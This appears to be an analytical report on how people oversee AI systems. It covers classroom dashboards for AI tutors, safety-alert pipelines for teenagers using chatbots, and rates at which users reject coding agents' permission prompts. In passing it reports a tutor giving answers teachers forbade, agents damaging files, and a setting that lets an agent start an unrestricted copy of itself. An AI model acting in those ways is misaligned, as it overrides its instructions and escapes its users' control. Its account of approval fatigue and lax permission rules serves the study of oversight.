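A status display wouldn't reveal such failures. After the Colleague AI pilot, the researchers had an AI model code the conversations. A person independently checked 50 of them and agreed with the model's most important codes 87% of the time. In 38% of conversations, pupils did less demanding thinking than the teacher had planned. When teachers had told the AI not to give direct answers, it still gave a final answer in 7.7% of their pupils' conversations, usually after trying hints. On the dashboard, all of these conversations would have looked like pupils working hard, with message counts rising. Even this unusually thorough analysis didn't check whether the AI's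 explanations were correct, and wrong explanations are the hardest harm to see.

Some dashboards use pupils' ratings of the AI's feedback. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a system for programming classes that alerts the instructor when a student clicks "dislike" on three pieces of AI feedback within one task. This is an easy way to find feedback that students consider useless, but it won't find a convincing wrong explanation, because a student who believes the explanation has no reason to dislike it.

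Without a dashboard, the teacher's attention tends to go to whoever asks for it. One of the Korean researchers observed three lessons, and in each, four or five of the 26 pupils took up most of the teacher's attention. The AI handled simple questions about spelling and grammar, which gave the teacher more time to walk around and check on progress. But the quieter pupils, who had never asked the teacher much, now asked even less and took their questions to the AI.

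The teacher also lost a useful source of information. Before the class had the AI, when several pupils asked the same question, the teacher knew to stop and explain the point to everyone. Once pupils took many of those questions to the AI, the teacher found it harder to tell what the class was struggling with. Myung and colleagues observed only one teacher, and the AI models were from 2024. But a better model might make the problem worse, since pupils would have even less need to ask a person.

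A teacher who walks around looking at screens can also be misled. On the weakest pupils' screens, the teacher would mostly have seen good English, since 86% of the sentences these pupils wrote with the AI's help were grammatically correct. In a test without the AI two or three weeks later, they correctly reused only 14% of their AI-assisted sentences, while the strongest pupils reused 66%.

A dashboard can correct some of these false impressions, but only if the teacher looks at it. In *Supporting teachers' interventions* (Herder, Swiecki and colleagues, 2018), teachers liked a monitoring tool for an earlier kind of online learning but made limited use of it because they couldn't teach and look at it at the same time.

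### What students want to keep private

Students might not want teachers to read everything, even if teachers had the time. The eight university students who tried Ma and colleagues' prototype were comfortable with instructors seeing a summary of what they had worked on, but several objected to sharing more. One didn't want an instructor to see the conversations, or even how many questions they had asked, in case it seemed like too many. Another wanted "immature ideas or incorrect hypotheses" to stay private.

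An AI tutor appeals to pupils partly because they can ask it questions that feel too stupid to ask in class. If they expect the teacher to read every word, some may stop asking or move to a chatbot that the school can't see. But a pupil's half-formed ideas and the AI's replies to them are also where a teacher would find evidence that the AI is teaching badly.

Ma and colleagues propose to hide transcripts by default and show instructors summaries, and some of their instructors wanted access to the details in individual cases. That may be a fair compromise for adults on a university course. But the AI's summary would largely determine which transcripts an instructor asks to see, and if the AI overlooks a problem, the instructor has no reason to look further. Khanmigo avoids this by letting teachers open everything, though this gives pupils less privacy. That seems the better choice for younger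 children, who are less able to judge when they need help.

### The experiment with smart glasses

The strongest evidence that live monitoring can work comes from 2018, before today's chatbots. Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University ran an experiment with 286 middle school pupils and eight teachers in 18 classrooms. The pupils practised maths for a week with an intelligent tutoring system, an earlier kind of AI tutor that sets problems, checks answers and gives hints.

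In some classes, the teacher wore smart glasses that displayed symbols above pupils' heads. According to The Hechinger Report, a "Zzz" appeared over a pupil who had done nothing for two minutes. Other symbols marked pupils who were clicking through hints without thinking or who kept getting answers wrong. The teacher could tap the air to open a more detailed screen about one pupil. In a second group of classes, teachers wore the glasses without the symbols or detailed screens, and could only view a pupil's screen from a distance. A third group taught without glasses.

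Pupils learned most when their teachers had the full glasses. Low achievers especially benefited, which narrowed the gap between them and stronger pupils. The researchers suspected that the symbols drew teachers' attention to quiet pupils who needed help, not just those with their hands up. If so, a good display can fix the problem seen in the Korean classrooms.

More than half of the gain over ordinary teaching appeared in the classes with the limited glasses. Pupils there were less likely to cheat their way through the exercises, and Tes (2018) quotes the researchers as saying that pupils may have worked harder because they knew the teacher was monitoring them. Holstein told The Hechinger Report that this effect would probably fade as the novelty wore off, and advised schools not to take the study as a reason for more surveillance. But classes with the full glasses did better than those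 with the limited ones, so the information seems to have helped too.

Later work broadly supports this, though none of it repeats the experiment on a large scale. *Teacher noticing and student learning in human-AI partnered classrooms* uses data from ten classrooms with such a tool to compare where teachers looked, which pupils they visited and whose detailed screens they opened. Opening the detailed screen was most strongly associated with learning gains. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that checking the detail behind the symbols is worth the effort, which makes it more frustrating that nobody reports how often teachers do the equivalent with AI chats.

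Holstein planned a large national study but had to postpone it when schools closed for the pandemic. IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, lists a project to develop Lumilo 2, a new version of the glasses. The benefits of monitoring tools in general look smaller. *A best-evidence meta-analysis of the effects of digital monitoring tools for teachers* combines 14 studies and puts the effect on achievement at 0.12, which would normally mean about an eighth of a standard deviation.

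The glasses experiment is good evidence that a live display can help teachers teach, but much weaker evidence that teachers would catch a chatbot's mistakes. Holstein's team measured what pupils learned, and the symbols marked pupils who were struggling, not errors in the software's maths. Unlike an open-ended chatbot, the older software set its own problems and had the correct answers, so it could reliably detect when a pupil was going wrong.

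This matters for the pupil with the inequality, because a chatbot that teaches a false rule may also mark the pupil's answers by that rule, and a dashboard that relies on that marking will show success. If the pupil then answers a few questions with a fixed answer key, the mistake shows up as a run of wrong answers. Eedi's multiple-choice questions already make this possible. A teacher can check 30 sets of quiz results in a couple of minutes to find out which transcripts to read.

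## Do alerts bring a worrying conversation to an adult in time?

When a teacher can't read every transcript, software can scan them all and alert an adult to the few that look dangerous. The adult normally doesn't see the rest. Schools and AI companies like this because it covers chats that a busy adult would never open, including those a pupil has at home late at night.

Alerts bring some worrying conversations to an adult. But even a good scanner can produce mostly false flags, and the email may sit unread. In 2026, testers posing as teenagers talked to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without the linked parent receiving any notice. Adults also learn much more from alerts about the child than about the AI, because the scanners look for things like threats, sexual content and talk of self-harm. An AI tutor that teaches a false rule about fractions doesn't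 trigger an alert.

### Who gets the email when Khanmigo flags a chat

Khanmigo's moderation software checks the text and images in a pupil's conversations. Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* explains who receives the software's email alerts, which also appear as notifications on the platform.

If a child got Khanmigo through a parent, the parent receives the alert. If the school district provided it, an alert during a Khanmigo assignment goes to the teacher who set the work, and an alert at any other time goes to the primary teacher of every class that the district has synced with the platform.

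A secondary school pupil with six subjects could therefore have six teachers who receive the same email. Each might reasonably assume that another will deal with it, and Khan Academy's rules don't specify which of them should respond. A school can prevent this by deciding in advance who responds, but only if it realises the problem exists. Co-teachers get no alerts, although in American schools they are often special education teachers, who may know a vulnerable pupil better than any of the teachers who are alerted.

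The rules also leave out some parents. When a pupil has Khanmigo through the district, only the school gets the alert, even if a parent has connected to the account. The parent can find the flagged chat only by checking the history. If a pupil writes something frightening on a Saturday night, the email waits in a teacher's inbox even if the parent is at home.

Districts can choose to have administrators emailed as well when a flag is severe enough. Those emails clearly mark the issue as serious, but emails to teachers look the same whether the flag is for a rude joke or a suicide threat. Since the software already grades severity for administrators, Khan Academy could presumably add the same label to teachers' emails with little work. The label would help most on days when a teacher gets many alerts.

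### Why a good scanner still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose pupils have 10,000 chats with an AI tutor, and 10 of those chats are worrying enough that an adult should know. Suppose also that a good scanner flags 90% of the worrying chats and only 2% of the harmless ones.

The alert system flags 9 of the 10 worrying chats and 2% of the other 9,990, which is about 200. The adults therefore receive about 209 flags, of which 9, or about 4%, are real. There are about 22 false alarms for each real alert.

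The general formula is:

share of flags that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·a)

Here r is the share of chats that are worrying, d is the share of worrying chats that the scanner flags, and a is the share of harmless chats that it flags by mistake. When r is tiny, harmless chats so outnumber worrying ones that even a low value of a can make most flags false alarms. Improving d hardly helps. A scanner that caught all 10 worrying chats would still produce 210 flags, and fewer than 5% would be real.

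Reducing a, the share of harmless chats wrongly flagged, helps much more. If the scanner wrongly flagged only 0.2% of them, there would be about 20 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones, and an adult could easily check all 29. But the simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before flagging a chat, which also makes the scanner miss more worrying chats. If it then caught only 6 of the 10, the adult would have fewer false alarms to check, but four children would go unnoticed instead of one.

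A company's accuracy figures are easy to misread because a scanner that wrongly flags only 2% of harmless chats can still be wrong in 96% of its alerts.

### False alarms in Kansas

American schools had this problem before they had AI tutors. The US company Gaggle sells software that scans emails, documents and other material in pupils' school accounts. Gaggle's staff look at flagged items before the company alerts a school.

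The Associated Press obtained records of Gaggle's alerts from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and reported on them in 2025. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

An alert in Lawrence was thus far more likely to be real than a flag in the worked example. This is because Gaggle's staff had already thrown out some of the scanner's mistakes, and the software looks for problems, such as bullying, that are much more common than suicidal plans. The workload seems manageable, since ten months of alerts averaged about six each weekday, about two of them genuine.

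The district's officials therefore saw about 400 real incidents, many of which they would probably never have found by reading pupils' files at random. That is a substantial benefit, but the records can't show how many incidents Gaggle missed, because a school has no reason to investigate a document that nobody flagged. A false alarm takes a minute to dismiss, and a pupil may also have to explain a piece of homework to a school official.

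### What the Rori tutor's filter caught

There is better information about Rori, a maths chatbot on WhatsApp used mainly by low-income pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. In *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*, Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when 8,168 people used a new feature between February and May 2024. The feature was a short conversation about how ability grows with practice, written by GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model.

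A filter checked every message between Rori and the pupil. It combined a list of swear words with an OpenAI moderation model, which scores a message from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment and self-harm. After a low-risk flag, Rori asked the pupil to write something more suitable. After a high-risk flag, it ended the conversation, told the pupil that "a real person needs to look at this", and emailed the team.

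Pupils sent 54,384 messages, and the filter flagged fewer than 8 in every 10,000. The researchers read the 27 conversations with flagged messages and agreed that every flagged message deserved some correction, so by that standard there were no false alarms.

In eleven weeks, the team received only one high-risk flag, the kind that calls in a person. It was a false alarm, because the message contained violent language but no sign of self-harm. One case can't establish a rate, but a false alarm is what we would expect from the formula when real emergencies are very rare.

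To look for misses, the researchers also read 48 unflagged conversations in which at least one message had scored 0.1 or higher. They found that 40 contained something that called for caution or correction. With the 27 flagged conversations, that makes 67, of which the filter caught 40%. Most of the bad messages were rude or sexual, and GPT-3.5 handled 37 of the 40 well without help, so the misses did little harm here. But the detection rate was still much lower than the accuracy of the flags would suggest.

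The true rate could be even lower, because a disclosure in understated, ordinary words might score below 0.1. In an earlier classroom test, the team read 100 random conversations and found nothing that the filter should have caught. That is reassuring about common problems, but if one conversation in 1,000 contained a disclosure of abuse, a random sample of 100 would include no such disclosure about nine times out of ten.

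Rori's conversations were also unusually safe. Rori led each one, ended every message with a question and stopped after about ten turns. A pupil alone with an open-ended chatbot has many more chances to raise something serious.

Levonian and Henkel (2024), in *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, argue that ending the chat and handing it to a human is more ethical than having the AI improvise a reply. They admit that simply stopping isn't ideal, and suggest connecting the pupil to a live person or a contact at school. Their concern is justified, because a child who has just disclosed abuse and gets silence in return may not try again. The design therefore depends on how quickly the person who receives the email responds.

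The moderation filter flagged none of the AI's own messages, the worst of which scored just 0.044. That is reassuring about abusive content, but the filter doesn't check maths and would have no reason to flag an answer that confused 2πr with πr². Levonian and colleagues warn that a small slip like this can leave a pupil with a lasting misconception.

### What ChatGPT tells a parent

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent who links accounts with a teenager can turn off features such as voice and set hours when ChatGPT won't work. Khanmigo lets a worried parent open the chat history, but ChatGPT's controls don't let parents read conversations or monitor them live, so they have to rely on OpenAI to notice that something is wrong.

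First, the parent's and teenager's accounts have to be linked. One of them invites the other, who has to accept, so a parent can't link them without the teenager's consent. A teenager can link with only one parent. Either of them can undo the link at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. That message is a useful warning, but unlinking also stops the safety notices.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many families have linked accounts, but Snapchat's figures suggest that the number could be low. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million teenage users in the country, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. ChatGPT's share may well be higher, since lawsuits and news reports have given parents more reason to act. But if it were also 2%, even a perfect alert system would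 warn the parents of only one in 50 teenagers in danger.

Once accounts are linked, safety notices are on by default. Software looks for messages that suggest serious self-harm or relate to acts of violence, and a small team of specially trained reviewers reads what it flags. In self-harm cases they look for signs of acute distress, and in violence cases they decide whether to act against the account. The parent may then get an email, text or push notification that gives the kind of problem OpenAI detected and, for self-harm, where to find help, but doesn't include the conversation.

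At first the notices covered only self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI extended them to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, and in August it said it was adding notices about eating disorders. OpenAI has accepted from the start that some alarms will be false. *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of its launch announcement, describes alerting a parent as better than staying silent.

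### What the reviewers add, and what they cost

The reviewers exist because most flags are false. Suppose they read the 209 flags, correctly dismiss 190 of the 200 false ones and pass on 8 of the 9 real ones. Parents then receive 18 notices, of which 44% are real. They are much more likely to take these notices seriously than if only 4% were real, as would happen without review.

Human review misses one more case and delays alerts while the flags wait in the queue. Reviewers also have to judge a stranger from text alone, whereas a teacher who gets a Khanmigo alert may know that the pupil is writing a horror story for English, or that her brother died last month.

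A small team could probably review flagged chats at ChatGPT's scale only if the software is very selective. Suppose teenagers have 10 million chats a day and the software wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, or about 200,000. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can read 240 in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI would need more than 800 reviewers working every day. If the team is small, the software must flag a far smaller share of harmless chats, so it probably misses more worrying ones too.

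In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin, a campaigner for children's online safety, asked for the numbers needed to settle this: how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. The request is reasonable, since OpenAI offers the notices as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* already lists a comparable count, 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. The company could add the number of notices it sends to parents and the typical delay between a teenager's message and the notice.

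### Testing the notices

Without such figures, the best evidence comes from testers who pose as teenagers in trouble. Some of them sell rival products. BrightCanary, which makes monitoring software for parents, reported in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* that its explicit messages triggered no notices. The company stands to gain from that result, so independent tests deserve more weight.

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested the notices in November 2025. Its testers explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm, and according to Engadget the notices took 24 hours or more to arrive. That delay could be fatal for a teenager who plans to act the same night, though it may be acceptable for one who has been feeling low for weeks.

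The organisation's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran a larger test in 2026, before and after OpenAI launched a teenage version of ChatGPT on August 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parent account received a notice.

Fowler (2026) gives the institute's own account of the tests in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, said she had cut herself before and wanted to do worse, and kept talking about it for 15 minutes. On another account, a tester wrote that she needed a plan to end her life and continued for half an hour. Other chats lasted an hour. Across the project, the testers received four notices, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive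 subjects.

OpenAI disputes the test, saying that much of it took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Fowler replies that OpenAI disclosed this delay only after the tests, and that the testers also saw failures well after that period.

The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That would fit OpenAI's approach, since *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. But accounts with weeks of history had probably also been linked for longer, so the four notices also fit OpenAI's explanation of a linking delay. To separate the two explanations, testers could link a set of accounts, use them for harmless homework for a week, and only then mention suicide. If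 no notices came, the linking delay couldn't be the reason.

Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, it matters to families. A parent may well set up the controls on the evening they first worry about a child, and would reasonably expect the notices to work that night. The settings page would be a good place to warn them that the notices might not.

The institute takes money from charities and industry, including some of the companies whose products it rates, and is campaigning for OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. It says it has full editorial independence. Its finding that no notices came is a simple observation that OpenAI could have contradicted using its logs, but the company has instead argued about the timing.

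Until a notice arrives, any help has to come from the chatbot. The institute's clinical reviewers identified prompts that called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to those prompts before the August launch and in 23% afterwards. OpenAI says its larger data show hotline information appearing more often for under-18s over the same period. Both could be true, since OpenAI counts how often real users see the information and the institute counts how often a fixed set of prompts produces it.

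Some teenagers fall outside the system because ChatGPT classifies them as adults. Over a week, the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They talked about middle school homework and eventually said several times that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short to show that it fails. Even so, a delay that long could leave a 13-year-old outside the system during a crisis.

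### When people saw the flag and had to decide

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. People at OpenAI reviewed the account and banned it. They considered telling the police but decided not to. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people, six of them at a local school, and then herself.

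OpenAI confirmed these facts soon afterwards. In the Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company says it refers a user to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. The decision seems to have been deliberate, since Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated it.

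O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave a fuller account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The company had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts, because a person planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing to ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

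People who were at the school give a different account in lawsuits filed in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, and that executives responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about the executive named in the suits "absolutely false" and said public relations played no part. No court has ruled on the allegations.

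The alert worked in both OpenAI's and the plaintiffs' versions of events. The software flagged the right account among hundreds of millions, eight months early, and people reviewed it. In OpenAI's version, the reviewers misjudged the danger or applied too strict a rule, while in the plaintiffs' version they judged the danger correctly but lacked the authority to act. Better software would not have fixed either problem, although better detection of the user's second account might have given the reviewers another chance.

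The reviewers in June 2025 didn't know which of the violent accounts in front of them belonged to a future killer. It would be much easier to judge whether their decision was reasonable if we knew how many accounts they banned that year for similar conversations. Reporting every such account looks easy to defend if there were only a few dozen. If there were thousands, and one of those users went on to kill, the same rule would also have sent police to thousands of people who never hurt anyone.

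Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether the police should see it, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). If OpenAI published how many accounts it reviewed and how many decisions it reversed, outsiders could begin to judge its old and new thresholds for referring messages to the police.

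ChatGPT could not have alerted a parent in time, because it had no parental controls in June 2025 and its notices about violence began more than a year later. Those notices go only to parents of teenagers with linked accounts, and they stop when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18. For adults, a decision about violence usually involves only OpenAI and the user unless the company calls the police.

### The case for telling parents less

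OpenAI could let parents read full transcripts and judge for themselves, as Khan Academy does, but it has a decent argument for not doing so. Teenagers ask chatbots about sex, religion, their parents and many other things that are private but not dangerous. As in the classroom, they might take those questions elsewhere if adults could read everything. A narrow alert keeps those conversations private and still gives parents some chance of hearing about the worst conversations.

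Many adults dislike the scanning itself. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' fury when OpenAI disclosed that reviewers read some chats and may report threats to the police. After Tumbler Ridge, political pressure favored more reporting, but experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public* urged caution about a new law. Both reactions make sense, because a narrower reporting rule exposes fewer harmless people but leaves more dangerous cases with the company.

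A parent is also sometimes the wrong person to tell. A teenager may be thinking of self-harm because of violence at home, and alerting a parent could make the danger worse. Software is unlikely to know this, but a trained reviewer who has read the conversation might. For pupils with school accounts, Khan Academy alerts only the teacher, who may not see the alert on a Saturday night. Leaving parents out of the alert gives such a child some protection, although a connected parent can still open the flagged chat.

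The strongest argument for alerts is that without them, usually no adult would read the conversation at all. A teacher with 30 pupils won't read a midnight chat, and neither will most parents of a 16-year-old. If alerts catch even a third of emergencies, an adult can try to help those children. But parents can weigh that benefit properly only if they know that alerts miss the other two-thirds. A parent who takes the absence of alerts as proof that all is well may ask fewer questions at dinner, and for many teenagers those questions are a better safeguard than the software.

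## How often do people stop or reject what their AI assistant does?

Before an AI assistant runs a command or changes a file on a computer, it shows a permission prompt, and the user has to allow or deny the step. The user may get dozens of these prompts in an afternoon, whereas a parent may wait months for an alert about a chatbot.

Users nearly always approve what their AI assistant asks to do. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that people using its programming assistant, Claude Code, approved 97% of its permission requests. Many had also given it standing permissions so that it would ask less often. Some of these approvals are surely careless, but most requests are harmless, so a user who read every one would also approve nearly all of them.

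The best data on this question comes from Claude Code, whose users aren't typical consumers. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), they spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and people in software jobs are the largest group. They understand commands better than most people do, which should help them supervise, but they also see far more approval prompts than someone who occasionally asks an assistant to book a table, which probably hurts their supervision.

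### From 93% to 97%

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code asked by default before every file change and command when Anthropic launched an alternative to the prompts in March 2026. Microsoft's programming tool, VS Code, can also ask for approval frequently. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), the assistant stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, including every time it checked a word count.

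Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accepted 93% of prompts. The 97% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The share of prompts that users rejected therefore fell from 7% to 3%. The assistant may have improved, or users may have become less attentive. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so a change in method could also account for some of the drop.

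The company suspects approval fatigue, the habit of granting permission requests without reading them after many harmless ones. Suppose a user gets 100 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At ten seconds each, the user would spend nearly three hours over ten days reading harmless requests for every dangerous one. Many people would stop reading, and most of them would see no harm from it for a long time.

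### Why a careful user would also approve nearly everything

Data from OpenAI's Codex, a rival to Claude Code, give some idea of how rarely an agent's request should be refused. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. The other 720 would normally have required the user's permission. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 and denied 7.

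If the reviewer was right each time, a person who read all 720 requests carefully would have approved 99% of them, and a person who read none would have approved 100%. Claude Code's users approved 97%, so they rejected a larger share than OpenAI's reviewer did. Their approval rate is therefore compatible with careful reading, but it doesn't prove that they were careful, because the two products ask for approval at different points and the reviewer makes mistakes. As with the tutors who supervised LearnLM, an intervention rate is weak evidence of the detection rate when errors are rare.

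A rejection doesn't always mean that the user caught something dangerous. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Anthropic's 3% figure doesn't separate the two, so some of those rejections could be of harmless commands that were part of a plan the user no longer wanted.

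### Plans get a different answer

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rejection rate for individual permission requests, so they evidently don't approve everything.

When users review a plan, they are judging something they already have views on. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A developer who asked for a faster login page can tell at once that a plan to redesign the whole site is wrong, but may have no opinion on an individual command that Claude runs to make the page faster.

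Commands can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, gives the example of an approval prompt for "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports, and reading those prompts more slowly might not have helped.

The contrast with plans doesn't prove that users ignore commands. A plan is much more likely to need changes than a command is to be dangerous, and users who reject a plan may just be asking for a better one. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, while a command may come after dozens of other interruptions that day.

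Anthropic could learn more by measuring how long each prompt stays on the screen. If users approve a 200-character command as quickly as a 10-character one, they aren't reading the longer one.

### Permission in advance

Users who tire of approval prompts can turn many of them off. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* describes a prompt that lets users extend an approval to the rest of the session, the whole project or all future sessions.

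In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

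Many of the rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the assistant run a Python program that deletes files or uploads them to a stranger. Anthropic says 43% of users had a rule of this kind and another 5% allowed every command. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether these are shares of all active command-line users. If they are, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect approved everything.

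Trębacz and colleagues found the same Python rule among a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its restrictions off.

The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that still appear. It leaves out every action that a rule had already allowed and every session without prompts, so the share of all actions that a person looked at and approved must be much lower. Automatic approval, which turns off prompts, contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, and these users had no chance to reject the action. We can't estimate the risk of automatic approval from these reports because nobody knows how many sessions with it ended well.

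### Do experienced users watch, or look away?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In a turn, Claude works from a user's message until it stops, typically for about 45 seconds.

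Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This may mean that people gradually stop supervising, but Anthropic favors the explanation that they change how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

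A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for interruptions to make up for the lost approvals. Let x be the percentage of turns in which a user who approves steps by hand rejects at least one of them. Treating all sessions as equally long, and x as the same for everyone, the number of interventions per 100 turns is:

new users: 0.8x + 5

experienced users: 0.6x + 9

Experienced users intervene more often overall if users reject something in fewer than 20% of manually approved turns, and less often if the figure is higher. At exactly 20%, both groups intervene equally often. Anthropic could calculate the actual rejection rate from its logs but hasn't published it.

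People interrupt Claude for several reasons, so the number of interruptions doesn't measure how often they correct it. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, users found Claude slow or excessive, and in 7% they had already got enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct Claude in only about 3% of turns.

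The comparison also involves different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic says they may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

To decide between the two readings, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time and compare similar tasks with and without automatic approval. Most importantly, it should count the harmful actions in each and how many of them the user stopped before they did damage. Experienced users have changed how they supervise if they stop as many harmful actions by watching as they used to stop by denying permission, but they are supervising less if they stop fewer, no matter how often they interrupt.

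### Steering the work is different from checking its safety

No one has published those counts yet, but other evidence suggests that each reading is partly right. Developers closely watch whether the assistant is doing what they wanted, but they seem much less careful about whether a particular step is dangerous.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. Much more often, they let the assistant finish and then objected, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46% of prompts. Together, interruptions and objections followed half of all prompts.

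These users were clearly paying attention. Objecting afterwards also works well for most code, because the developer can have the assistant rewrite it, but it is too late if the assistant has already deleted the only copy of a file. Watching live has the same weakness, since a command can finish before the user interrupts it, while a permission prompt at least appears before the command runs.

Frequent objections don't guarantee safe results either. Users pushed back about as often in sessions where the assistant wrote nearly all the code as in sessions where they wrote it themselves, but an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.12 in the second.

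The clearest evidence against full compensation comes from *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026). In the survey, 57% said they watched the assistant's output and intervened when needed. They mostly stepped in because it had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they asked for. Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason.

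Meanwhile, 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who reviewed code carefully, 61% said the same. Developers who gave their assistants more freedom were also more likely to approve the remaining requests without looking closely, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving these assistants, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also click through more prompts, although the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how much people used the tools. These figures are self-reported, but few developers would exaggerate their carelessness in a survey.

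### People who don't write software

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't appear to have published how often ordinary users say no when their assistants ask them to confirm an action. The best evidence on people who don't work in software comes from experiments, where participants don't risk losing real money or email.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action themselves, and an AI reviewer decided for a second group. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

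The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant asked, and then they often said yes. With four rules each, the group must have had 35 members. They faced 245 unrequested actions and let 148 (60%) through, including 133 that they personally approved. The group that decided every action separately blocked 20 percentage points more, so it still let about 40% through.

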